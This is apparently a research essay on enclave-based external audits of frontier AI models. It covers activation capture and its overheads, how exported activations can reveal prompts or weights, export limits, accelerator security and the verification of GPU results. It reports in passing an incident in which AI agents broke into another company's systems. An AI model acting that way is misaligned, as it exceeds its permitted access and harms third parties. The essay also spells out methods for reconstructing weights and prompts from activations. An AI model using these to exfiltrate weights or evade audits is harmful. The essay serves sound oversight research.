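A laboratory doesn't want its weights or serving code to leak, and an auditor doesn't want the laboratory to see its test questions, because the laboratory could train its next model on them. Alejandro Tlaie, who led the work at Pour Demain, had already argued in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) for looking inside models. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts auditors' access into three levels. Black-box access means sending queries and reading the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as activations or the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. White-box access covers everything, including the right to retrain the model.

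In Pour Demain's design, the auditor supplies a dataset and the test code, and the laboratory supplies the weights and the serving software. Both parties can use attestation to check what the enclave is running. The test runs inside the enclave, and only the results of the agreed computation leave it.

The design gives auditors four tools. Activation capture copies vectors out of the running model. Steering adds a chosen vector to the residual stream so auditors can see how the output changes. In models whose layers contain many alternative blocks, called experts, expert-routing analysis records which experts process each token. Input gradients measure how strongly each part of the input affects a chosen output.

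vLLM-Lens works on the residual stream, so it covers capture and steering. Gradients require a backward pass through the model, which serving software normally doesn't perform. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a conference paper with a very similar design, describes the underlying enclaves as production-ready but the interface for such instruments as a design that still needs implementation and testing.

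GLM-5.1's weights are public, so the test put no laboratory's secrets at risk. Two other trials come closer to a real audit, although neither captured activations. The trial with Anthropic and the UK institute used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, and a public set of biology questions. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that each party could approve or deny every computation, and that the evaluation took under two hours. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) notes that the sample had only five rows.

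Trask and colleagues then tested Google's proprietary Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an H100 enclave on private prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. Only aggregate scores left the enclave. The researchers believe this was the first such test to protect both a frontier company's weights and another organization's private benchmark.

The enclave ran on Google's own cloud. Trask and colleagues state that the protection holds as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer don't collude. When the cloud provider also owns the model, the auditor is hiding its prompts from the party with physical access to the machine. An independent host would make the arrangement more convincing.

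### What the auditor can be sure of

McCann-Sayles and Verma say that auditors can know they are testing the correct weights. An enclave can prove only that it loaded a file with a particular hash, so the auditor still needs evidence that the laboratory's public service uses the same file. The service could attest to the same hash, or the auditor could compare answers from the enclave and the service, though that would be weaker evidence.

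Completeness is easier to verify in this test than when monitoring a live service. The auditor chooses every input, so it would notice if a run were missing from the results.

The laboratory's serving code is harder to deal with, because the auditor has to trust code that the laboratory may want to keep secret. Trask and colleagues let each side hide parts of its code, provided that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list. None of those functions can send data out of the enclave, so hidden serving code can't leak the auditor's prompts. However, the list has to include ordinary arithmetic, and a dishonest laboratory could use that alone to compute harmless-looking activations and place them where the capture tool reads. The auditor would therefore have to read the code around the capture point. Steering offers a partial check, because changing an activation should change the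 answer only if the activation is genuine.

Trask and colleagues rely on reproducible builds for the code that both sides can see. Everyone who compiles the public source should get the same hash, so one honest person who gets a different hash can expose a substitution.

### How hooks capture activations

vLLM-Lens is a plugin for vLLM, the serving program. It attaches hooks, which are short Python functions that run each time a layer finishes. vLLM processes many requests together in a batch, so the hook first looks up which rows of the layer's output belong to the request under study. It copies those rows to CPU memory and compresses them without loss. When the answer is complete, the library returns the activations with the text. If several GPUs share the work of each layer, the hook needs only one GPU's copy.

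In the enclave, that CPU memory belongs to the protected virtual machine, so the activations cross the PCIe bus encrypted. The links between the GPUs are probably less secure, because Hopper's multi-GPU mode leaves NVLink unencrypted.

Hooks slow inference mainly because they prevent the use of CUDA graphs. When the GPU replays a step recorded in a graph, the CPU doesn't go through the model's Python code layer by layer, so a hook in that code never runs. vLLM-Lens therefore turns graphs off, and the CPU submits each operation separately (eager mode). Each token then takes hundreds of submissions, and protected mode adds a delay to each one.

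McCann-Sayles and Verma report these times:

| Configuration | Unprotected | Protected | Added by protected mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM with CUDA graphs | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11% |
| vLLM in eager mode | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33% |
| vLLM-Lens, also eager | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38% |

Pour Demain's headline result is an overhead of 33 to 38% for GLM-5.1 with vLLM-Lens. But the report lists GLM-5.1's results separately and only as percentages (6.7% with graphs and 33.4% with vLLM-Lens). The table's times in seconds, which give the 38% figure, must come from another model, which the report doesn't name. The headline range therefore seems to combine results from two models.

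The headline percentage also leaves out the slowdown from turning graphs off (eager mode), because both the protected and the unprotected runs of vLLM-Lens had them off. Ordinary serving took 0.445 seconds, and capture took 3.5 times as long without protection and 4.9 times as long with it. Of the 1.72 seconds that protected capture added, eager mode accounts for 1.14, protected mode for 0.53, and the hooks for about 0.05. Without protection, vLLM-Lens was slightly faster than plain eager mode, which suggests that the measurements vary by at least a percent or two.

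The size of the protection penalty fits what others have measured. Asad and Grunseid found a penalty of 12 microseconds per submission on a B200. At that rate, 0.53 seconds corresponds to about 44,000 submissions, or 440 per token for a 100-token answer. McCann-Sayles and Verma don't give the answer's length, so this only shows that the explanation is plausible. Asad and Grunseid conclude that confidential serving needs full graphs. They also expect a larger eager-mode penalty for models with many experts on several GPUs, which need more submissions per step.

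These ratios may not apply to other workloads. The CPU submits the same operations whether a batch contains one request or a hundred, so larger batches spread the delay over more work. McCann-Sayles and Verma don't state their batch size, but an auditor who sends thousands of prompts at once will probably see a much smaller slowdown than one who studies a single conversation. Without an enclave, vLLM-Lens was only about 20% slower than plain vLLM when its developers captured one layer of a 30-billion-parameter model over 1,000 completions. They also ran three lie-detection probes on GLM-5, the predecessor of GLM-5.1, over 371 samples in under six minutes, using 20 unprotected H100s.

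Auditors are often short of time, though. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside evaluators had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. At the ratio in the table, a ten-hour job would take about two days.

### Capturing activations without giving up graphs

McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest, as future work, running only the hooked layers in eager mode and the rest in graphs. This would help most when the auditor wants few layers, and not at all when the auditor wants every layer. Suppose a model has 80 layers and each contributes equally to the 1.62 seconds that eager mode added under protection. Running one layer in eager mode would then add about 0.02 seconds, plus a small delay from starting two graphs instead of one.

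It is unclear whether vLLM-Lens has since adopted this remedy. Two other tools avoid the problem by making the capture part of the recording. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes how IBM's plugin does this. Before the recording starts, the plugin reserves a fixed buffer for each layer to be captured. The recording includes a copy into that buffer, so the GPU repeats the copy at every replay without running Python code. Ordinary code collects the buffers' contents after each step. Ko and colleagues say the overhead is small but give no figure.

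*Language Model Security Modules* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads activations during generation and withholds an answer if a probe or similar detector finds a problem. In tests with vLLM's default optimizations on, it kept at least 96% of normal throughput on two 4-billion-parameter models, while the integrations that other designs require kept between 17 and 85%. The tests didn't use an enclave, but if the same loss applied on top of protected mode, the unnamed model in the Tinfoil table would need about 0.51 seconds instead of 2.17. The system also doesn't export the activations it reads. Exporting them would add transfer time, which should be small if the software sends each step's activations together.

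The slowdown in Pour Demain's test therefore looks like a limitation of one library. A run that combines recorded capture with protected mode on a large model would settle the question, but nobody appears to have published one.

vLLM Hook could also make the export easier to verify, because it reads a configuration file that lists which layers, attention heads and tokens to capture. One example selects about forty heads and only the last token. If the enclave includes this file in its attestation, both sides can confirm what the tool captures, which would address Gloria Z's concern about unmeasured options. The plugin can also recover attention scores that the model never holds in memory as a full table, by saving the vectors used to compute them and repeating the calculation afterwards.

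Batching also creates a risk that activations end up with the wrong request. Requests join and leave the batch constantly, so a row that belonged to one user may belong to another a moment later. When Zhang and colleagues tested software that tracked rows instead of requests and didn't clear old data, it released 878 answers to harmful prompts that the same policy otherwise refused. Their system ties all data to a request identifier, and it treats missing activations as a failure and withholds the answer. An export for a verifier would need the same two rules to achieve binding and completeness, even with an honest operator.

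### What activations reveal about the prompt

Once the activations are in the enclave, the two sides have to agree on what may leave it. Raw activations can expose the auditor's prompts to anyone who has the weights. The vector that enters the first layer for each token is that token's entry in the model's embedding table, sometimes combined with its position, so someone with the table can look up the text.

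At deeper layers, recovering the text takes a search. In a language model that reads from left to right, the activation at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point. Someone with the weights can therefore try every token in the first position, keep the one whose activation matches, and move on to the next. For a prompt of S tokens and a vocabulary of V, this takes at most S × V trials, compared with up to V^S for guessing the whole prompt at once. With 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, that is at most 100 million trials, which a single server could run. Someone without the weights could instead train a decoder if they can collect enough pairs of known text and activations.

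This complicates the obvious safeguard of letting the laboratory inspect everything before it leaves. The laboratory has the weights, so employees who see raw activations can reconstruct the auditor's questions. An automatic filter inside the enclave, running code that both sides have approved, avoids this problem.

In a live service, the prompts belong to users and the verifier receives the activations. A regulator that collects raw activations from a public chatbot should therefore treat them as it would the conversations themselves.

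### What activations reveal about the weights

The laboratory is concerned about what an auditor can learn about the model. A raw export immediately reveals some details that laboratories often keep secret. The length of a vector is the width of the model, the number of captured layers may show its depth, and routing records show how many experts it uses.

Even ordinary outputs can leak some of this. Charnock and colleagues cite research that worked out a model's size and architecture from the probabilities it returned. The width leaks because the final layer computes

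z = U·h

where h is a vector of D numbers and z contains one score for each of the V words in the vocabulary. V is usually much larger than D, so the scores from many prompts vary in only about D independent directions. Counting these directions gives the width.

Activations on both sides of a linear operation reveal more. Many parts of a transformer multiply a vector by a fixed matrix W. If an auditor exports the inputs and outputs of such an operation for D suitable tokens and arranges them as the columns of matrices X and Y, then

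Y = W·X, so W = Y·X⁻¹

At a width of 8,192, about 8,200 tokens are enough to solve for all 67 million numbers in a square matrix W, apart from rounding errors. Exporting only the residual stream between layers is safer, because the computation from one layer to the next is not linear. An attacker could still use the data to train an imitation of the layer.

Input gradients can leak model weights even more directly than activations can. For a linear function w·x, the gradient with respect to x is the weight vector w. A language model is far from linear, but there is still good reason to restrict gradients more tightly than activations.

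### Vectors, summaries and verdicts

The parties can reduce these risks by exporting less. For example, an audit might run 1,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens each on a model with 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and 140 GB of weights.

| What leaves the enclave | Total size | What the auditor can still do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, all layers | 1.3 TB | Apply any new probe at any layer |
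| Residual stream, one layer | 16 GB | Apply new probes at that layer |
| Average over each prompt, one layer | 16 MB | Apply new probes to whole prompts |
| One probe score per prompt | 4 KB | Choose a different threshold |
| One yes or no per prompt | 125 bytes | Count the alarms |

The full export is more than nine times the size of the model, so it could carry the weights if the auditor's code disguised them as activations. The scores of a single probe can carry at most 4 KB.

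Averages look much safer than raw vectors, but an auditor who chooses the prompts can undo them. Suppose it submits a prompt of n tokens and then the same prompt with one more token. The earlier activations don't change, so if the two averages are m and m′, the activation of the new token is

(n + 1)·m′ − n·m

Rounding errors grow with n, but the attacker can keep the prompts short. Probe scores have a similar weakness. Each score is one linear equation in the activation, so D different probes on the same token give enough equations to solve for the whole vector.

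The laboratory's protection therefore comes from a limit on the total data exported over the whole audit. An export of k bits can't reveal more than k bits about the weights, whatever questions the auditor asks. The limit has to cover repeat visits, and also other auditors if they might pool their results. It protects better against theft of the full model than against the loss of small secrets such as the model's width, which fits in two bytes.

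How much auditors lose under such a limit depends on what they are looking for. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained probes to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. They first gave the probes only the text of the answers, then added word probabilities, and then added hidden layers one at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output. Only the first of these layers made a crucial difference. On kinds of lies that the probes hadn't seen in training, more layers didn't always help, while larger probes did.

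When they looked for a developer who answers a query with the model's response to some other input, the layers nearest the input helped most instead. This second experiment used small classifiers they had trained themselves, so the result may not carry over to language models. But it is a reason not to fix one layer for every audit, especially since this form of cheating is a failure of binding.

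Tools already exist for the smaller exports. vLLM Hook can return whole vectors, their averages or their lengths. One of Zhang and colleagues' policies uses a transcoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a combination of 163,840 features, many of which each respond to a single concept. The policy uses only 15 of them. Exporting those 15 feature values would give an auditor more information than a single score and reveal much less than the full vector.

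### Controlling the exit

Pour Demain's design restricts and monitors what leaves the enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that the test also demonstrated this access control, but they don't describe the rules it enforced. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a governed exit that limits how much an auditor can extract, together with an interface that never exposes the raw weights.

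The procedure in PySyft, OpenMined's framework, is an example of such rules. One party starts and pays for the enclave, and can shut it down but has no other privilege. Each side can upload a mock version of its model or dataset, so that the other can write compatible code without seeing the real one. Both then upload their code and private files, and nothing runs until both have approved it. In the Gemini trial, the enclave released the aggregate scores, and the parties then shut it down.

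This works well for a fixed benchmark, where one approval covers the whole test. Interpretability research is harder, because the result of one experiment usually determines the next, and each new piece of code needs another approval. A laboratory could approve a general rule in advance, such as allowing any probe on any layer as long as the total export stays below an agreed number of bytes. The auditor could then train hundreds of probes inside the enclave without further approval and export only the scores of the best, so the activations would never have to leave.

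Companies now have a much cruder way to control what outsiders publish. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. An enclave with an agreed export limit would at least settle what auditors may take away before either side knows what they will find.

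## Enclaves for other accelerators: Graphcore, TPUs and Trainium

Frontier laboratories also run their models on non-Nvidia chips. Anthropic uses Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips alongside Nvidia's GPUs, and in October 2025 OpenAI announced deals with AMD and Broadcom to supplement its Nvidia fleet. According to elsiejang1's early 2026 blog post *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, Nvidia's GPUs appeared to be the only accelerators in these fleets with confidential computing on the chip itself. An export mechanism that requires this feature would not cover everything the laboratories run.

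### Built-in and bridged protection

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes two ways to bring an accelerator into an enclave. With built-in protection, the accelerator isolates its own memory, encrypts whatever leaves it and signs an attestation. With bridged protection, an accelerator without these features is attached to a CPU enclave, and the CPU or the hypervisor blocks everything outside that enclave from accessing the accelerator.

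Built-in protection has two variants. If only the accelerator holds the decryption key, the host passes on ciphertext it can't read, so the CPU needs no enclave. If the accelerator shares a key with a CPU enclave, as Nvidia's GPUs do, the data are in plaintext in both the accelerator and the enclave.

| Arrangement | Where an exported activation is in plaintext | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|
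| Built in, key held only by the accelerator | Inside the accelerator | The accelerator and its program |
| Built in, key shared with a CPU enclave | Inside the accelerator and the CPU enclave | Both processors and the software on each |
| Bridged | Inside both, and on the bus between them | Both processors, their software, the bus, and whatever restricts access to the accelerator |

The table covers a single accelerator, because Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the links between accelerators out of scope. They say that bridging is "not airtight", since data reach the accelerator unencrypted. For an export, tampering would be as serious as eavesdropping, because someone with equipment on the bus could replace the activations and the CPU enclave would sign the replacements as genuine. If the accelerator can't attest to its identity, the enclave also can't verify that the device on the other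 end is the declared chip.

Enclaves switch off debugging features such as breakpoints, memory dumps and performance counters because they could leak data. This prevents an outside tool from pulling activations out of a protected accelerator, so the capture code has to be part of the program the enclave loads.

Some security standards would forbid even that. The think tank RAND defines five levels of protection for model weights and recommends the top two for frontier models. According to elsiejang1's summary, code in the enclave at the second-highest level may output only the model's response, not intermediate values. Activations are intermediate values, so a laboratory that followed this rule strictly couldn't export them. An agreement on activation export would need an explicit exception.

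### Graphcore's enclave on a chip

*Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2023) describes an accelerator that needs no CPU enclave. Microsoft and the British chip maker Graphcore added experimental extensions called ITX to Graphcore's GC200, a chip whose design they finished in 2020. The GC200 has 1,472 small cores, each with its own memory, about 900 MB in total. Because the chip computes from this memory instead of HBM, an activation stays on the die until the program sends it out.

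The root of trust is the Confidential Compute Unit, a separate microcontroller on the circuit board. When it first starts, it generates a random secret and makes it inaccessible to all later firmware. It derives its signing keys from this secret and from hashes of the firmware, so altered firmware gets different attestation keys. Graphcore never learns the secret, which partly answers Gloria Z's concern about chip keys, but Graphcore could still certify a key it generated itself.

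To create an enclave, the unit switches the chip into a trusted mode, wipes its memory and records its configuration. The host then cannot access the chip's memory or registers. The chip can leave trusted mode only through a reset, which erases the keys and the memory. Each enclave uses the whole chip, so no other program can run beside it and infer secrets from shared resources. The cores also have no caches or speculative execution, two common sources of leaks in CPUs. The host can still see how long each batch takes.

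Four encryption engines sit at the chip's edge, between the cores and the PCIe link. They handle data in frames of up to 1 KB, each with an identifier and an authentication tag. The compiler builds the identifier from the name of the data stream and the frame's position in it. A receiver can check the identifiers to detect whether the host has dropped, repeated or reordered frames.

A job can involve several parties who don't trust one another, such as a model developer and the owners of the training data. The developer compiles the model offline into a program and a job manifest. The manifest contains the program's hash and specifies which keys the chip loads for which data streams. The other parties can compile the same source and confirm they get the same result. Each party encrypts its contribution and uploads it to the host.

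When the host launches the job, the Confidential Compute Unit signs a report that covers the manifest, the chip's configuration, the parties' certificates and the list of parties who will receive the output. Each party checks the report and then sends its keys, encrypted so that only this unit can read them. The job begins running only after the unit has everyone's keys, so any party can prevent it by withholding its keys.

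Graphcore's compiler fixes the whole schedule in advance, including every transfer to the host, so the program's hash also covers what leaves the chip and when. On a GPU, the driver on the host controls which kernel runs next, so a verifier has to trust the driver too.

### A stream that only the verifier can read

The ITX manifest lists the parties who will receive the trained model, and the Confidential Compute Unit releases the model's key only to them. Vaswani and colleagues don't discuss exporting activations, but the same mechanism could probably do it. The compiler already maps every output to a stream, and each stream can have its own key. An extra stream could carry residual-stream activations from chosen layers, with the verifier as its only listed recipient. The host would store and forward ciphertext, and everyone would know before the run what the verifier would receive.

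The design could also keep a probe secret. The verifier would supply the probe's vector w as an encrypted input and receive the scores through an encrypted output. The laboratory could read the code that multiplies w by the activations, but not w itself.

These uses are inferred from the published design, and they depend on the program as well as the keys. The program marks which outgoing data the engines should encrypt, and everything else leaves in plaintext. It could also copy the same activations to a second recipient. Both sides would therefore have to review the program's source code. Even then, an operator who has the weights and the prompt can compute the activations, so exclusive access would mainly keep out the cloud provider and other outsiders.

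The attestation report identifies the party that supplied the weights, but Vaswani and colleagues do not list a hash of the weights among its contents. For binding, the program would have to supply one, as with Nvidia's GPUs.

Each encryption engine holds only 16 keys at a time, which is a problem for a public chatbot with many users. Vaswani and colleagues suggest running a small program in a CPU enclave to decrypt incoming requests and re-encrypt them in batches under fewer keys. The verifier would then have to trust the CPU's manufacturer to protect the prompts and answers, but the exported activations could bypass that enclave.

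### The prototype and its costs

Vaswani and colleagues tested ITX on a development board, using one of its two chips at a reduced clock speed. They trained three versions of ResNet, an image classifier, on a standard set of 60,000 small images. Protection increased training time by 58% for the smallest version, 14% for the middle one and 3% for the largest, so the paper's headline figure of under 5% applies only to the largest.

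Setting up and shutting down the enclave caused 96% of the added time, and encrypting data during the run caused the other 4%. Setup takes as long for a short job as for a long one, so it would hardly matter in a run that lasts for days.

However, the test put almost no load on the encryption engines. Each picture is about 3 KB, so even the fastest protected run, at 17,342 pictures per second, read only about 53 MB/s. Each engine can handle 16 GB/s, and two of them serve outgoing traffic, which in theory is enough for the 13 GB/s that all 80 layers produce in the earlier example. The verifier could also decrypt the data later on its own machines, whereas a B200 server has to decrypt it on the host's CPU as it arrives.

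The prototype also lacked the full design's check on the decrypted program, in which the chip hashes the program and compares the result with the manifest. An activation export would need this check most, because without it the attestation identifies a program but doesn't prove that the chip is running it. Vaswani and colleagues list the host replacing encrypted code as a threat that the check would counter.

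Someone with physical access to the board could also read the keys sent from the Confidential Compute Unit to the chip, or tamper with data on the unencrypted links between chips. A model with 140 GB of weights would need at least 156 GC200s, so its activations would constantly cross those links. Vaswani and colleagues propose moving the unit onto the die and encrypting the links in later chips.

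The security features took up less than 1% of the chip's area, but Vaswani and colleagues wrote in 2023 that significant work remained before production. SoftBank bought Graphcore in 2024, and no product with ITX appears to have followed.

### Google's TPUs

At a workshop in October 2025, a Google representative confirmed to elsiejang1 that TPUs did not yet support confidential computing. But Google had already hardened them for its own use. Its Private AI Compute service processes personal data from users' devices, and InfoQ (2025) reports that key parts of it run in AMD's CPU enclaves. Google states that it extended its Titanium security hardware to TPUs from the sixth generation on. Only attested software runs on the service's trusted machines, administrators can't access the workloads, and the machines attest to one another and encrypt the traffic between them.

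In November 2026, Google announced the TPU 8tx, a confidential inference system for governments and regulated companies. Hardwareluxx's *Google erweitert TPU-Portfolio* reports that the TPU 8tx uses the same chip design as the TPU 8t, Google's training system, but replaces the host's Arm processors with AMD's to support confidential computing. Google says the security features have almost no effect on speed.

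The change of host suggests that the 8tx relies on an AMD CPU enclave. Google may merely bridge the TPU to that enclave, or the new system may switch on security features already present in the existing chip. ETV Bharat's *Google Challenges Nvidia With Two New Specialised TPU Systems* (2026) reports Google's claim that it built security "directly into the hardware layer", which fits either design. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* page lists the system as "Coming soon" and describes no mechanism. A verifier would need to know whether the TPU signs its own attestation, and whether Google encrypts the link to the host and the links between TPUs.

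When Google runs its Gemini models on TPUs, it is both the operator under examination and the designer of the chip. Nvidia's customers don't have this problem, and even complete technical answers wouldn't solve it. If Google also certifies the TPUs' keys, as Nvidia does for its GPUs, the verifier would have to rely on Google's signature to check Google. The AMD processor adds an independent manufacturer, but only on the host's side. The problem is smaller for a laboratory that rents TPUs, because Google is then a separate company from the operator.

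Capturing activations on a TPU would also work differently than in the Pour Demain test. Google's XLA compiler fuses operations when it turns a model into a TPU program, so the developer would have to declare each wanted activation as an output before compiling. This resembles Graphcore's approach and shares its advantage that a hash of the compiled program would cover the capture instructions.

### Amazon's Trainium and AMD's GPUs

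Amazon relies on its Nitro System, which isolates customers' virtual machines from one another and from Amazon's own staff. The service terms guarantee that operators have no access, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that a third party has verified the controls. Amazon can also check a machine's software by attestation before releasing the key to a model's weights.

Nitro's enclaves, however, run on the CPU. In the public documentation for Trainium and Inferentia, elsiejang1 found no hardware memory encryption equivalent to Nvidia's confidential computing, though Nvidia mainly protects its GPU memory by blocking access to it, so the comparison is loose. The greater gap for a verifier is that neither Amazon chip appears to have an enclave that can attest to its own state. An export from Trainium would therefore be bridged, with activations presumably crossing to the host in plaintext, and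 Amazon would have to vouch for the accelerator, the host and the isolation between customers.

AMD's Instinct GPUs can join an AMD CPU enclave through the SEV-TIO extension. It follows TDISP, an industry standard for connecting devices to protected virtual machines, and encrypts traffic between the CPU enclave and the GPU. According to elsiejang1, this is still bridged protection because the GPU has no enclave of its own. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic criticize bridging mainly because data cross the bus unencrypted, which SEV-TIO prevents. A verifier would still lack evidence that nobody can read or change activations inside the GPU.

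Companies that sell access to models don't yet let customers require any of these protections. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined the companies' documentation as of May 2026. Neither Amazon's Bedrock nor Google's Vertex AI offered enclave-protected inference through its interface, and Anthropic and OpenAI documented no confidential inference. Ansari blames product decisions and thinks the technology is ready. That is a fair judgement of services on Nvidia GPUs, but Trainium has no documented accelerator enclave for a service to enable.

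### Mixed fleets and missing exports

A laboratory's weights are only as secure as the least secure chip that holds them, as elsiejang1 points out. The completeness of the activation record has a similar weakness, because an operator can move undeclared work to chips that don't export activations. There may be many such chips. In late 2025, Anthropic planned to use up to a million TPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google deploys new Axion CPUs and seventh-gen Ironwood TPU*. Even a fleet of only eighth-generation TPUs could have mixed support for confidential computing, because Google announced it for only one of that generation's four systems.

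Mixed fleets also make missing exports harder to interpret. When every chip in a fleet can export activations, a single response without a valid export is enough to prove a violation. If the operator of that fleet secretly diverts 1% of its traffic to machines that don't export, a verifier who sends 300 secret test prompts has about a 95% chance of receiving at least one such response.

Now suppose that 40% of the traffic legitimately goes to chips that can't export. A missing export then proves nothing by itself, so the verifier has to detect that the share of prompts without an export has risen from 40% to 41%. That takes about 26,000 prompts for the same 95% chance of detection, if the verifier accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. The calculation assumes that the legitimate share is stable and known to the verifier, but in practice it would probably change with demand.

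Requiring each covered model to run only on chips that can export activations would restore the simpler test. Laboratories can already restrict their most sensitive weights to protected hardware, but elsiejang1 expects this to become harder as fleets grow more varied.

Encryption could help enforce the rule. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the laboratory stores its weights encrypted, and a key server releases the key only to an enclave with the right attestation. Unprotected chips then couldn't run the model, unless the laboratory had kept an unencrypted copy from training. For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention preventing this by training inside an enclave or destroying the unencrypted weights after training. Either would leave the laboratory without direct access to the unencrypted weights, and a verifier would still need evidence that no earlier copy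 had survived.

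## CPU enclaves that check an untrusted accelerator

An accelerator needs no security features if a CPU enclave can check its results. The enclave gives the accelerator arithmetic to do and tests the answer. A wrong answer fails the test whether the accelerator made an error, the operator loaded different weights or someone altered the data on the bus. Accelerators without their own enclave, such as Trainium, could therefore supply activations that a verifier can trust.

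Checking an accelerator's work in an enclave only helps if it takes much less computation than doing the work, since otherwise the enclave might as well run the model itself. Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a neural network's work, can be checked this efficiently. In *Slalom*, Tramèr and Boneh (2018) used such checks to speed up image classifiers running in an Intel enclave. They wanted to protect customers of cloud services and did not consider exporting activations. But in their design every layer's activations pass through the enclave, so a verifier's code there could read or save them.

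### Freivalds' test

Each layer of a classifier multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple nonlinear function. In Slalom, the enclave sends the input to the GPU, which returns the product. The enclave checks the product, applies the nonlinear function and sends the result to the GPU as the next layer's input. The enclave can handle the nonlinear functions because they require little computation, about 1.5% of the total for the classifier VGG16 on one CPU thread.

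The test comes from a 1977 paper by Rusins Freivalds. Suppose the GPU returns a matrix C as the product of two n × n matrices A and B. The enclave draws a random vector r and compares

A(Br) with Cr

If C is correct, the two always agree. If C is wrong, they agree with probability at most 1/|S|, where |S| is the number of values each entry of r can take. Repeating the test k times with fresh vectors lowers this bound to 1/|S|^k.

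For example, with semicolons separating the rows, let

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [2 0; 1 5], so AB = [4 10; 10 20]

and suppose the GPU returns C = [4 10; 10 21], with one wrong entry. The enclave draws r = (3, 2). Then Br = (6, 13), A(Br) = (32, 70) and Cr = (32, 72), so the enclave rejects C. For any r, the two results differ by the second entry of r, so this error escapes only if that entry happens to be zero. With a million possible values, that happens once in a million draws.

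The operator must not learn r before returning C. If it knew that r = (3, 2), it could add 2 to the first entry of a row and subtract 3 from the second without changing Cr.

The test needs three matrix-vector multiplications, or 3n² multiplications, while the ordinary way of computing AB needs n³. At n = 8,192, checking takes about 2,700 times fewer multiplications. The saving disappears when a model processes a single vector x, as a chatbot does when it writes one token at a time, because computing xW takes only n² multiplications. Tramèr and Boneh restore the saving by having the enclave compute Wr once, which is enough because the weights W don't change. The enclave keeps both r and Wr secret. When the GPU returns y as the product xW, the enclave compares y·r with x·(Wr), which takes 2n multiplications, or about 16,000 instead of 67 million at n = 8,192.

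Tramèr and Boneh ran the test twice per layer, with about a million possible values for each entry. A wrong result from a 50-layer network would then pass with probability below 1 in 22 billion. The test requires exact arithmetic, so they converted all weights and activations to integers modulo a prime just below 2^24. This rounding lowered the classifiers' accuracy by at most half a percentage point.

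### Results on image networks

Slalom's test machine had an Nvidia Titan XP and a desktop CPU with an SGX enclave, an older Intel design. The table shows how many times faster Slalom was than running the whole network in the enclave.

| Network | Checked by the enclave | Checked, with inputs also hidden from the GPU |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 20.3 | 10.7 |
| MobileNet, modified to suit the scheme | 6.4 | 4.1 |
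| ResNet, several sizes | 6.6–14.4 | 4.4–9.0 |

The ResNet figures with hidden inputs come from a preliminary version that did all the necessary operations but didn't construct the masks properly.

That enclave's memory limit explains little of the speed-up, which was 19.5-fold on the same CPU outside the enclave. The limit does slow the baseline, because VGG16's weights take up 550 MB and the enclave has only 128 MB of protected memory. The secret vectors for the check need only 36 MB.

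Slalom is still much slower than an unprotected GPU. On the standard MobileNet, the enclave alone classified 16 images per second and the GPU alone classified 900. Slalom was 3.6 times as fast as the enclave, so it classified fewer than 60. The enclave was the bottleneck, and the GPU's calculations took at most 10% of the running time.

### Why language models strain the scheme

Slalom sends activations over the PCIe bus twice for every linear operation, which already came to over 50 MB per image for VGG16. A transformer layer typically has seven weight matrices, four in the attention step and three in the feed-forward block. The vectors inside the feed-forward block are wider than the residual stream, with 8,192 numbers compared with 3,072 in Llama-3.2-3B. With those proportions, the products that the GPU returns for one layer total more than eight times the size of the residual stream.

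In the earlier example, exporting the residual stream from all 80 layers took 13 GB/s. Returning every product would take over 100 GB/s, more than a PCIe link can carry. That assumes two bytes per number, but Slalom's integers need at least three. The GPU must also wait for the enclave about four times per layer, or 320 times per token.

Attention adds to the enclave's load. It multiplies activations by other activations, so the enclave can't prepare a secret Wr in advance. A nonlinear step between two of its multiplications needs the full table of attention scores, which fast GPU kernels never write out. The enclave must either receive that table or compute attention itself.

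In *SpliTEE*, Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues (2026) divided Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B between a GPU and an Intel TDX enclave, keeping attention in the enclave. The GPU alone was 10 to 27 times as fast as the enclave alone for answers of up to 800 tokens, but the divided version was only nearly twice as fast as the enclave alone. That result doesn't include any time for checking the GPU's work, because their design doesn't check it.

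### Hiding the activations from the GPU

Batan Arachchige and colleagues wanted to hide users' prompts from the company that runs the model. When they sent activations to the GPU unmasked, an attacker who trained a model on such activations reconstructed prompts with almost 80% accuracy. An auditor who sends secret test questions to an operator's machine likewise needs to hide them from the operator.

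The remedy is to add a random vector z to the activation x before sending it out. The GPU returns

W(x + z) = Wx + Wz

and the enclave subtracts Wz, which it has computed beforehand. Slalom does this with integers and draws z uniformly from the whole range, so the GPU sees what looks like random data. Batan Arachchige and colleagues keep ordinary floating-point numbers and add Gaussian noise instead. They scale the noise to the most that the activation could change if someone replaced a token. This avoids the conversion to integers, which noticeably changed the models' answers, and was up to 43% faster than their adaptation of Slalom. With the noise, the same kind of attack did no better than guessing tokens that unrelated prompts have in common.

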